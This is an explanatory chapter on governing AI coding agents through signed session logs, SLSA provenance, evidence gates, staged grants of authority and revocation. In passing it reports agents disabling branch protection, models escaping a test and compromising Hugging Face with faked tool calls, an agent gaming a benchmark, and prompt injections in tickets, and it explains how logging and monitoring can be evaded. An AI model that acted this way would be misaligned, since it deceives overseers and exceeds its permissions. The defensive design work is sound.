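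### SLSA's build and source levels

SLSA is a framework for protecting software from tampering. It compares a bill of materials to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the safety standards that make the label credible. The current version, 1.2, has separate tracks for building software and managing its source code.

The build track covers build provenance, a statement of which platform built a package and from which source. At level 1, the provenance exists. At level 2, a hosted platform builds the package and signs the provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing key. Build provenance can show that the program on the wholesaler's servers came from a particular commit, but not how that commit was written.

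The source track has four levels. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires a continuous history that nobody can rewrite, plus source provenance, which is a record of who made each change and which controls were in force. The code-hosting platform creates this record at the time of the change. Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the organisation's chosen controls on protected branches, and level 4 adds review by two people.

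With the level 2 record, Manji would not have had to reconstruct when agents had suspended Bashi AI's branch protection. SLSA prefers explicit records to inferences from a platform's settings, on the grounds that such settings are almost impossible to get right and keep right.

Neither SLSA track requires a record of which agent session produced the code. SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its source provenance, but organisations can add their own properties to the summary a platform issues for a revision. A company could define a property meaning "every agent session behind this revision has a signed record", which the platform would include only while enforcing that rule.

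### From session log to signed statement

Kainan and Hershman describe a process that comes down to five steps:

1. **Capture.** Software attached to the harness logs the prompts, the tool calls and their results, the agent's replies and its written reasoning. It can listen for events from the harness, read the harness's own transcript, or act as a proxy through which the agent's model and tool calls pass.
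2. **Bind.** The commit hash does not exist when the first session starts, so a temporary identifier can group the sessions until someone commits. The software then computes a hash of each log.
3. **Sign.** It puts the commit hash and the log hashes into one statement and signs it.
4. **Store.** A registry keeps the statement and the logs where the agent cannot change them.
5. **Check.** A gate fetches the statement before a merge or deployment, and blocks the change if the statement is missing or fails a check.

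The log hashes use SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. As with a commit hash, any edit changes the number, and cryptographers consider it infeasible to find another file with the same number. Signing the hashes therefore also protects the logs from undetected edits, while keeping the statement short.

The statement follows the format of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of software production. An in-toto statement has a subject, the thing it describes, identified by its hash. It also has a predicate containing the claims and a label for the predicate's type. SLSA's build provenance uses the same format with a different predicate, so existing tools can check the signatures.

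Suppose the gate gets the commit hash *h* directly from GitHub. The statement names a commit *s* and lists the hashes *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>n</sub> of the session logs. The gate fetches the logs *L*<sub>1</sub>, …, *L*<sub>n</sub> and continues only if an authorised signer's signature is valid and

*s* = *h* and SHA-256(*L*<sub>i</sub>) = *d*<sub>i</sub> for every *i*.

If someone edits the third log, its hash no longer equals *d*<sub>3</sub>. If someone reuses a genuine statement for another commit, *s* no longer equals *h*. The gate blocks the change in both cases.

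The statement cannot be part of the commit it describes, because adding it would change the commit's hash. The registry therefore has to look up statements by commit hash. It should also support searches in the other direction, so that if a tool turns out to be malicious, the company can list every session that used it and every commit those sessions affected. Neither Git nor an ordinary bill of materials makes this possible.

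The proposal is unclear about when to make the statement. Its examples describe a commit that is ready for review before merging, but a note recommends recording only commits that have reached the main branch, because developers often rewrite commits before then. Many teams use squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one new commit with a new hash. That commit does not exist until the merge, so a check before the merge cannot examine a statement about it. The simplest solution is to make the final statement after the merge and check it before deployment.

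### A record for the rate limit

Here is such a statement for the wholesaler's original rate limiter, shortened and in plain words:

| Field | Entry | What the gate can check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Commit 7d41c0e on main | The pipeline is about to deploy this commit |
| Ticket | ORD-318, "Limit orders per customer" | The ticket exists and an authorised person approved the work |
| Sessions | One, with the address and SHA-256 hash of its log | The stored log has this hash |
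| Harness and model | Names and versions, with the model requested and the model used | Both are on the approved list |
| Tools | File reading and writing, shell, ticket system | All are on the approved list |
| Owner | The developer who started the session | The developer still works there |
| Reviewer | The colleague who approved the pull request | GitHub has the approval, and the reviewer is not the owner |
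| Result | Completed | The session ended normally |

This statement would pass every check even with the four-server flaw still in the code, because none of its fields depends on the number of servers. But it would help an auditor who asks six months later why the limit is 20 orders and not 200. The log would show that the ticket contained no number and that the agent chose one without asking anyone, along with any reason it gave at the time.

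A valid statement can contain much less than this one. Kainan and Hershman require the name and version of the harness but make the models, the tools and the ticket optional. A company that wants to know which model wrote its code has to require the model field at its own gate.

In the paper's example of a developer working with an agent, Ada is both owner and reviewer. A rule that only checks whether the reviewer field is filled in would accept this, so a company that promises separation of duties has to compare the two names. The reviewer field holds a login or an email address, which doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the decision. Bashi AI's records had the same gap.

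Action approvals may be missing too. The proposal lists prompts, reasoning, tool calls and replies as events, although a harness can add others. To know who clicked "allow" before a script emptied the orders table, the wholesaler has to log the click as an additional event. Kainan and Hershman quote an OWASP Foundation security standard that calls for records of security-critical actions to include the approver, the time and the action's parameters.

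### Comparisons and judgments

Some rules require only a comparison between fields. Others require an opinion about what the agent did:

| Software can compare | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|
| The statement names an approved ticket | The code does what the ticket asks |
| The agent received the current coding guidelines | The agent followed them |
| The log contains no call to the live order database | The agent needed everything it did read |
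| The reviewer and the owner are different accounts | The reviewer understood the change |

A policy engine, a program that applies written rules to structured data, can handle the left-hand column. It always gives the same answer for the same data, and a person can work out why it blocked a change.

For the right-hand column, Kainan and Hershman suggest giving the session log to a model. This could be a decision model that picks from fixed answers and gives a score, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, or a general language model acting as a judge, which they call the most flexible and expensive choice. The verdict goes into a second signed statement, which names the evaluator and its version and leaves the original unchanged. If the evaluator later proves unreliable, the company can find every change that relied on it.

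The paper gives no error rates for any of these evaluators, and the rates matter a great deal. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 changes in a month strayed from their task. An evaluator that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would catch nine bad changes, miss one, and flag about 50 good ones, so roughly five in six flags would be false. If its verdict blocked merges, someone would have to unblock those 50 good changes. Kainan and Hershman intend these evaluators to pick out cases for people to review, which is a more realistic use.

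The evaluator also has some of the coding agent's weaknesses. If a customer's email in the ticket contained a hidden instruction, the log would too, and the instruction could mislead both models. In the paper's example, one Claude model evaluates another's session, so both may miss the same problems. The agent wrote the reasoning in the log, so an evaluator should give more weight to the tool calls and their results.

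### Signed logs that are wrong

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that a statement is true or complete. Their sample log, which records an agent adding a rate limiter, is an unintended example. The hash it gives for the finished file is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, and the model's name includes the date 1 July 2026, although the session took place in April.

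These are presumably placeholders, since Kainan and Hershman state that the examples do not come from a real deployment. But a signature on this log would still be valid. A gate that compared the logged hash with the committed file would detect the first mistake, while one that checked only the signature would miss both.

Real transcripts can contain falsehoods as well. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation that found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Software that copies the harness's transcript could copy such fakes into the log. A record made by the tool itself, such as a database's log of the commands it received, is better evidence that a call took place.

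The same incident also makes it hard to be sure what an agent can't reach. The agents passed messages through an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. The paper's examples also store session logs in Artifactory. A coding agent may have good reason to read and write packages there, so a company would have to give the logs separate permissions.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

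A 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, showed that malicious software can carry a valid signature. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm in about six minutes, according to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The packages stole passwords and access tokens from the computers that installed them and infected other packages that the victim maintained.

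The attackers published the packages without needing to forge a signature. TanStack had a workflow that ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's own permissions. The attackers used it to plant malicious code in a cache, a store of downloaded files that different workflows share. When TanStack's release workflow next ran, it loaded the planted code, which took a short-lived identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

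The packages therefore came with valid provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and branch. Several reports described it as SLSA build level 3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes this, saying that npm's provenance reaches only level 2 and that a level 3 platform would have prevented the attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but its argument is sound because level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting false entries in another's cache.

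SLSA also acknowledges that its framework doesn't cover the misconfigured workflow that let the attackers in, and that a rule requiring the expected builder would have accepted the packages, because that builder did produce them. Checking the packages against the outcomes of the workflow runs would have exposed the attack. Both runs that published the packages ended in failure, and an alert for packages published during failed runs could have caught them within minutes.

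A session record can fail in the same way if hostile code runs where the software collects or signs the logs. Kainan and Hershman want the signing key and the log store outside the agent's reach. But the capture software may be attached to the harness, which they count among the components an agent can influence. An agent with a developer's full permissions might be able to switch the capture software off. A proxy on another machine is harder to tamper with, but it records only the calls that pass through it.

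A company has to check the log of an agent session against what GitHub, the ticket system and the databases recorded. It cannot confirm the log by repeating the session, because the same prompt can produce different output each time, as the TODO Group, a network of corporate open-source offices, notes. A company can check a suspicious package by having someone else rebuild it on separate machines if the build is reproducible, since a clean copy will differ from a poisoned one.

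Session logs could still have been useful after the TanStack attack. According to OSV, the attackers made the malicious component's installation fail after its code had run, so npm discarded the component and left no trace of it in the folder where it keeps installed packages. A log with the time of each install command would show which agent sessions had fetched TanStack packages that evening, and therefore which passwords to replace.

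This approach remains largely untested. Kainan and Hershman describe their system's components but do not report running them, so nobody knows how many sessions the capture software would miss or how many good changes the gate would block. The TODO Group describes a similar experimental project, OpenFab, which signs a record after the code passes its checks and requires a set number of human approvals.

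### Sessions missing from a record

A gate can easily block a change that has no record. A record that lists only three of four sessions is much harder to catch, because its signature and all three hashes will be valid. The fourth session may have run on a computer without the capture software, or the software may have crashed. Kainan and Hershman say that absence is not a pass, but a gate can apply that rule only when it can detect the absence.

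The file hashes in the logs could reveal some of the gaps, because the sample log gives a file's hash after the agent has written to it. Suppose the last recorded session left the rate-limiter file with a hash starting 4c2e, but the file in the commit has a hash starting 91b7. Then something outside the record changed the file, perhaps an unrecorded session or the developer fixing a typing mistake by hand, and the company can ask which. The comparison works less well if agents edit files through shell commands, which the log may not record as file changes.

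This method would miss sessions that changed no files, such as one that only looked up customers' orders in the live database. To find those, the company would have to start from the database's access log and look for matching sessions. It could also compare the number of recorded sessions with the usage its model provider bills for.

The hashes protect a log only after the software computes them. In the paper's example, the first session ends at 08:52 and the software creates the statement at 09:11. Anyone able to edit the log in those 19 minutes could change it without leaving a trace. Recording each event as it happens in storage that allows additions but not edits would close most of that gap.

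### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A hash is of little use if the log it was computed from has been deleted, and Claude Code keeps its transcripts for only about 30 days by default. Audits often happen later than that, and security investigations can too. The TanStack attack hit the software company Grafana Labs on 11 May, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. The security firm Mandiant began searching the company's logs on 1 June and found no evidence of tampering with the production code. If the logs had been kept for only 30 days, Mandiant would have had nine days left to search those from the day of the attack. A finding that nothing happened also depends on the logs being complete.

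Keeping every session log forever creates a different problem, because the logs contain whatever the agent read. The wholesaler's logs might include a customer's email, a page of real orders or a password that appeared in an error message. Thieves would want these logs, and data-protection law may require the company to delete parts of them.

Kainan and Hershman point out that the signed statement survives when someone deletes a log. The company can still prove that a session took place and which model and tools the statement listed, but can no longer prove what the agent did. Removing only the customer's email from the log causes the same problem, because the edited log has a new hash and fails the gate's check.

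The software should remove passwords and unnecessary personal data before computing the hash. It could then hash each event separately and sign the list of hashes, so the company could later delete the event containing the email and still verify all the others. Each event should include random characters before hashing. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number until one matched.

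Deleting personal data from the repository is more disruptive. If an agent copies the customer's email into a test file and commits it, the email becomes part of the Git history. Each commit's hash depends on the commits before it, so removing the email changes the hash of every later commit. The signed statements about those commits would then refer to commits that no longer exist in the repository.

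SLSA allows such removals only for legal or privacy reasons. It requires a documented process and recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person carry out each removal together. The company should also keep a table that matches the old hashes to the new ones, so the earlier statements remain usable.

### When the EU's logging duties apply

The European Union's AI Act does not currently oblige companies to keep session logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems will have to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is in force, amended the Act in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

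Annex III covers uses of AI such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Kainan and Hershman explain that the duties apply to a high-risk system in operation and do not automatically extend to the tools developers used to build another product. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, that system will have to keep logs of its operation. A coding agent does not become high-risk just because it wrote part of the bank's software. The wholesaler's rate limiter is ordinary software and contains no AI.

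Where the duties apply, the providers and users of a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule. A company could use the same period for its coding agents, but six months may be too short for an audit covering a whole year. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the amended text, shows that the EU's data-protection rules still apply to personal data processed under the Act.

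A company could still bring itself within the Act by reusing the logs. Session logs record in detail how each developer works, and a manager might have an AI system rate developers from them. That system could count as a high-risk use in employment, with its own logging duties, even though the coding agent that produced the logs is not high-risk.

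## What evidence each wider grant of authority needs

A signed record can show which sessions produced the wholesaler's rate limiter and who approved it. The wholesaler must still use that evidence to decide what the agent may do next. Two proposals from 2026 address this decision. Koch sets rules for what may count as evidence for a single step, such as a merge. Krentsel and colleagues propose maintaining an argument for trusting the software, with a list of events that would invalidate it.

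### What counts as evidence for one step

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) treats an agent's output as a set of claims. A file of test results may be incomplete, irrelevant to the claim, or out of date. Even good evidence only makes a change eligible for the next step. Someone with authority must still permit that step, and the system must confirm afterwards that it happened.

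The central rule is that each source of evidence can establish only certain properties. A test run can show how code behaves under test, but not that a person approved it. Let *R* be the set of properties a claim requires. For each passing piece of evidence *i*, let *P*<sub>i</sub> be the properties it is supposed to establish and *C*<sub>i</sub> the properties the company trusts its source to establish. The evidence is sufficient only if

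*R* ⊆ (*P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ (*P*<sub>n</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>n</sub>)

and no other evidence about the same claim has failed. The second condition stops a passing test from hiding a failing one.

Suppose the claim is that no customer can place more than 70 orders in ten seconds. *R* contains two properties: the limit works on one server, and it works across all four. If the company trusts its test suite only for the first, the gate stays shut however many tests pass. But somebody had to think to include the second property in *R*. Koch's rules do not protect against mistakes in the requirements, so the original limiter would have passed a gate whose requirements covered only one server.

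The criteria are fixed before checking begins, so nobody can relax them after a failure and try again in the same cycle. If a person waives a requirement, the gate records "waived", not "pass". Koch also sorts reviewers into five classes of independence, from an agent checking its own work to a separate organisation. Using a different prompt or model is not enough to put a second AI reviewer in the top two classes.

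Koch specifies these rules carefully and offers schemas, code and tests as evidence that software can apply them consistently. The proposal has no results from production yet, and Koch has not shown that the rules work with live coding agents or reduce defects. Koch proposes a field study to compare the rules with ordinary review.

### An argument with owners and expiry conditions

Krentsel and colleagues start with the ways software can pass every check and still disappoint people. One is the model gap, which let the four-server flaw through the tests. Another is the requirement gap, where the written requirements differ from what people want. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made the store about six times faster by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them.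 Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever customers put in it.

They argue that nobody can prove either gap closed for software in a changing world, because people often discover what they want only when they see the software running, and a more detailed model of the world is still a model. A one-off approval is not enough, so they propose a versioned assurance argument that links the main claim to its evidence, assumptions, approved scope, owners and the conditions that would invalidate it.

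One assumption about the repaired rate limiter would be that every production server uses the same shared store of tokens. The engineer who runs the servers would own this assumption, and the argument would no longer be valid if a server outside the store began taking orders. Krentsel and colleagues want a monitor for each important assumption that software can observe. A monitor for this one could compare the list of live servers with the list of those connected to the store. If the wholesaler added a fifth server for the Christmas rush and forgot to connect it, the monitor could raise an alarm before any customer exceeded the limit.

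Krentsel and colleagues support the framework with a table of known failures sorted by gap, not with an experiment. The sorting is persuasive, but in hindsight almost any failure can look like a missing requirement or a false assumption. The table does not show that a team would have written down the right requirement or assumption beforehand.

The proposals are fairly compatible. A gate like Koch's could check each change against the current version of the argument, and people would revise the argument when failures occurred in use.

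### The rate-limit agent at four stages

Suppose the wholesaler widens its agent's authority one stage at a time, and only for the order service:

| Stage | Claim | New systems and credentials | What withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tests | Its tests fail when the rate limit is wrong | Read access to the ticket and code; write access to the test folder on its own branch | It weakens a test without reporting it, or its tests miss a seeded fault they should catch |
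| Editing production code | Its changes follow an approved plan and are ready for review | Write access to the order service's code on its own branch, but not to the pipeline's configuration | It edits something outside the plan, or a serious fault gets past review |
| Merging | It merges only revisions with a person's approval and a current passing check | An account that can merge into main but cannot change branch protection or give an approval that counts | Any merge lacks the required evidence |
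| Deploying | The approved revision reaches all four servers, and the pipeline reverses a harmful release within ten minutes | A deployment token for the order service and read access to its live measurements | The wrong revision runs, or a rollback fails or takes too long |

At the first stage, the evidence can take little effort to gather because the tests cannot change what customers use. The wholesaler deliberately adds faults to the limiter and checks that the tests catch them. Someone who knows the business confirms the expected numbers, 20 orders and five a second. The tests may still not reflect production, because even good tests can run on the wrong number of servers.

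Before the agent edits production code, a person should approve a plan that contains those numbers. A separate session then writes tests from the plan, the pipeline runs them on four test servers, and a colleague reviews the code. The wholesaler should also record what reviewers change. Jarmak points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that a reviewer might approve every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting the dates or the customer it covers. The approval rate would be 100%, yet the agent would repeat those mistakes if it worked alone. Even a careful review leaves some doubt about whether the ticket captured what the business wanted.

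Authority to merge requires evidence about the gate as well as the code. The wholesaler can run Manji's algorithm every night and try merges that ought to fail, such as one with an approval for an earlier revision. In a test copy, it should also disable a component the gate relies on and confirm that merging stops. Jarmak built a queue to hold certain decisions for a person, but an audit found that some scripts continued when a required component was missing.

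These checks don't show whether the approver read the change. Under the table, the agent can carry out a merge, but a person must approve it. Removing that approval would be a further grant of authority, and it would need evidence for a different claim, that the agent's changes are sound without human review. The main evidence would be the corrections recorded at the previous stage. A rate limiter would be a poor place to start, because a faulty change could turn away paying customers.

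For deployment, Krentsel and colleagues suggest moving from simulation to a shadow deployment, then to a few customers and finally to everyone. In a shadow deployment, the new limiter receives copies of real orders and records which ones it would refuse, without refusing any. A week in shadow deployment might show that a supermarket chain sends 60 orders at once every Monday morning, 40 of which the limiter would refuse. The tests would miss this because the ticket doesn't mention the chain.

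The wholesaler should also rehearse a failed build, a lost reply and a rollback when only two servers have been updated. Doubt remains about conditions that did not arise during the trial, such as the Christmas peak.

### Why a record at one stage does not carry over

Suppose the agent has drafted 400 sets of tests without a complaint. That record includes no attempts to release the right revision or roll back a bad one, because the agent had no credential to do either. In a similar example from Jarmak, hundreds of clean service restarts do not show that an agent can safely replace the system's passwords and keys.

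The record may also overstate how well the agent drafts tests. Weak tests pass without drawing attention, unlike faulty deployments, which soon annoy customers. An absence of complaints is therefore poor evidence even that the agent's tests are good.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent has made *n* changes with no serious failure. If each change has the same independent probability *p* of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

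(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same calculation works for other confidence levels. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies learned by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

If the wholesaler's agent has made 150 clean changes in six months, the upper bound on its rate of serious failures is about 2%. At 300 changes a year, it could still cause six serious failures annually. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean changes, or ten years. If one change failed, the requirement would rise to about 4,700 changes.

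Jarmak concludes that an agent's local record cannot justify some kinds of authority, because serious failures are too rare for the record to rule them out. Krentsel and colleagues cite an Anthropic review of 141,006 evaluation runs, including three in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Those were hacking exercises, so the rate does not apply to ordinary coding, but a failure that rare would have only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 150 changes.

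The bound also holds only if the wholesaler notices every serious failure. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 4%. The original limiter, for example, would have counted as a clean change until a customer's script got past it.

The changes must also be independent. If the 150 changes came in 15 batches of near-identical edits that succeed or fail together, the wholesaler has only 15 trials, and up to 18% of batches could be bad.

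### A new model, tool or task

The failure rate *p* belongs to one agent doing one kind of work. Suppose the wholesaler switched to a new model after the 120th change, and six of the earlier changes were database migrations, which alter how the database stores its records. The clean record then gives very different bounds depending on the question:

| Changes counted | Clean changes | 95% upper bound |
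|---|---|---|
| All changes | 150 | 2.0% |
| Changes by the new model | 30 | 9.5% |
| Database migrations | 6 | 39% |
| Database migrations by the new model | 0 | 100% |

A dashboard that pools everything would still show 2%. A new tool causes the same problem, because a new deployment command can fail in ways the old one could not. Jarmak would also reopen the question after a change to the prompts or the harness.

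The old record still has some value, because the new model may well be better than its predecessor. But using it means assuming that the agent is at least as reliable as before, which the old changes cannot test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents rest on assumptions that audits do not check, and that a certified limit can shift substantially when those assumptions change. The evidence also depends on how evaluators chose the cases and defined a failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) stresses that a reported 0% failure rate without a stated number of trials does not even establish that there were no failures.

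A company can keep a fixed set of past tasks, including some with seeded faults, and rerun it whenever the model or harness changes. *Soei* (2026) proposes this kind of replay for coding agents, with automatic demotion if a model upgrade makes the results worse. Koch proposes listing what each piece of evidence depends on. A new model would then void an AI reviewer's findings but not a signed record of how a package was built, so the company would not have to repeat every check.

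### Wider authority that nobody granted

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's authority grows by accident. A company is replacing a workspace-wide token with narrow permissions for each task. During the transition, a few named connectors, which link agents to other services, may still use the old token.

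Several releases later, a coding agent working from an out-of-date branch has to add a connector. It reuses a convenient function that supplies the broad token. The tests pass because their stand-in for the permission system authorises every tool. The connector works, but agents that use it can now do far more than their tasks require. Barnes and colleagues worried about a series of small extensions that each looked reasonable, but in this case nobody considered whether to extend the agents' authority.

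Wang, Hao and colleagues propose recording the rule about narrow permissions, with its exceptions and their expiry dates, and checking each patch against that record. If the check cannot establish which credential a connector will use, the change waits for a person to review it. The researchers built a review tool for these records and tested three ways of presenting the evidence with ten participants. No participant approved an unsafe change in any format, including plain source fragments, so the cases were too easy to show whether the record helps.

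As a simpler check, the wholesaler could use the test-drafting agent's token each night to attempt a merge and a deployment in a test copy with the real permission rules. Both attempts should fail, and the wholesaler would raise an alarm if either succeeded. This would catch an overly broad token even if nobody knew how the agent had got it.

An agent's authority can also widen as it learns from its users. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to judge when it needs closer oversight. This meets a need, since the 21 engineers in Shukla's survey found it frustrating to set the right level of oversight themselves. However, the agent's authority may widen without a person ever agreeing to it.

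*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that teams record explicit decisions in a versioned file. In its example, an agent updates dependencies unattended, but any change to the login system needs a plan that a person has approved. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation before an agent moves up a level. The wholesaler could let an agent like Hedwig use its record to propose a wider level of authority, as long as a person must approve the proposal.

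### Limits on subagents

An agent with permission to deploy may start a second agent, called a subagent, to do one part of its work. A subagent that only has to write tests does not need deployment rights, and having them adds a serious risk. It may read a ticket that contains a hidden instruction. It also runs code it has just written, so a careless test of the release script could trigger a real release.

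Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, uses a test-writing subagent as an example and sets the rule that delegated permissions can only shrink. If *K*<sub>0</sub> is the set of permissions a person holds, *K*<sub>1</sub> the agent's set and *K*<sub>2</sub> the subagent's, then

*K*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *K*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *K*<sub>0</sub>.

A delegated permission cannot outlast the original. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar rule to the purpose of the work, the data, the operations and the destinations of results. It also limits how many more times an agent can delegate.

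The rule only sets an upper limit, so a subagent with all of its parent's permissions, including deployment, still satisfies *K*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *K*<sub>1</sub>. The wholesaler should therefore give the subagent only the permissions its task requires. To write tests, it needs to read the code, write to the test folder and run the tests. Tallam's prototype applied the shrinking rule correctly in every trial, but Tallam has not evaluated the full design with live agents.

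Harnesses differ in how a parent agent's permissions affect its subagents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, found that subagents in OpenCode inherit only their parent's prohibitions. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), several permissive modes in the parent session override a subagent's own permission mode, so a test-writing subagent configured to ask before acting might not ask. Giving the subagent a separate token without deployment rights is safer because that restriction does not depend on the harness's settings.

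### Withdrawing permission

Stopping an agent may not stop the subagents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how subagents can keep running unnoticed after the agent supervising them has ended. Suppose the wholesaler revokes an agent's deployment token at 14:05, but a subagent has its own token, valid until 17:00. The subagent can release code for almost three more hours.

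Checking current authority before every privileged action would close this gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes cancelling all active tokens along the chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. Short expiry times limit the damage if the cancellation fails.

An agent should lose permission more easily than it gains it. In *The Digital Apprentice*, demotion is automatic when quality falls, but promotion needs a person. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent only for the category of incident it has been handling badly. The wholesaler could likewise suspend the agent's database migrations after a bad one and let its other work continue. If the agent merges a change without evidence, however, the wholesaler should stop all of the agent's merging, because such a merge suggests the gate itself is broken.

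A sensitive trigger will sometimes demote an agent that is working as expected. Suppose the wholesaler accepts that 2% of changes need a small repair after merging, and moves the agent down a stage if two or more in a block of 50 need one. An agent with exactly the accepted rate has about a 26% chance of being moved down after any one block. That may be tolerable, because a false alarm only adds some extra review until a person restores the permission.

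Before restoring the agent's authority, the wholesaler has to find out what failed. Krentsel and colleagues advise preserving the evidence first, then deciding whether the fault was in the code, the requirements, the assumed conditions, the tests or a safeguard. If the wholesaler repaired only the original rate limiter's code, it would still be testing on a single server, and another mistake of the same kind could pass those tests.

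### Matching the evidence to the risk

Gathering all this evidence costs money and delays releases. Krentsel and colleagues recommend cheap automated checks for routine changes, and more realistic tests and human attention where the consequences are serious, the assumptions doubtful or the effects hard to reverse. They also suggest running the cheapest tests first, so that the expensive ones are run only on changes that pass.

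As a rough example, if as many as 2% of deployments could fail seriously, at a cost of $20,000 each, the expected loss would be up to $400 per deployment. An hour of review costing $80 would pay for itself if it prevented a fifth of those failures.

If a staged release confines each failure to one of the four servers and cuts its cost to $5,000, the expected loss falls to $100. The same review would then have to prevent four-fifths of the failures to pay for itself. Limiting the damage can therefore be a better investment than adding another reviewer. For a wording change where a mistake costs $50, the expected loss at the same rate is $1, so an hour of review would cost more than it could save.

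The sum is much less useful for an action that could ruin the company, because both the probability and the loss are guesses. Jarmak recommends that irreversible actions with wide effects always need a person's authorisation, however good the agent's record. At the wholesaler, a person would still have to authorise deleting the old table of delivery addresses, even if the agent deployed every ordinary change. If nobody is available to decide, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to actions the company can undo.

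They would also measure productivity over the whole process, including review and testing, and reduce agents' autonomy if the agents do not improve productivity at the required level of assurance. Saving a developer two hours of coding would not justify wider authority if checking the agent's work took three extra hours.
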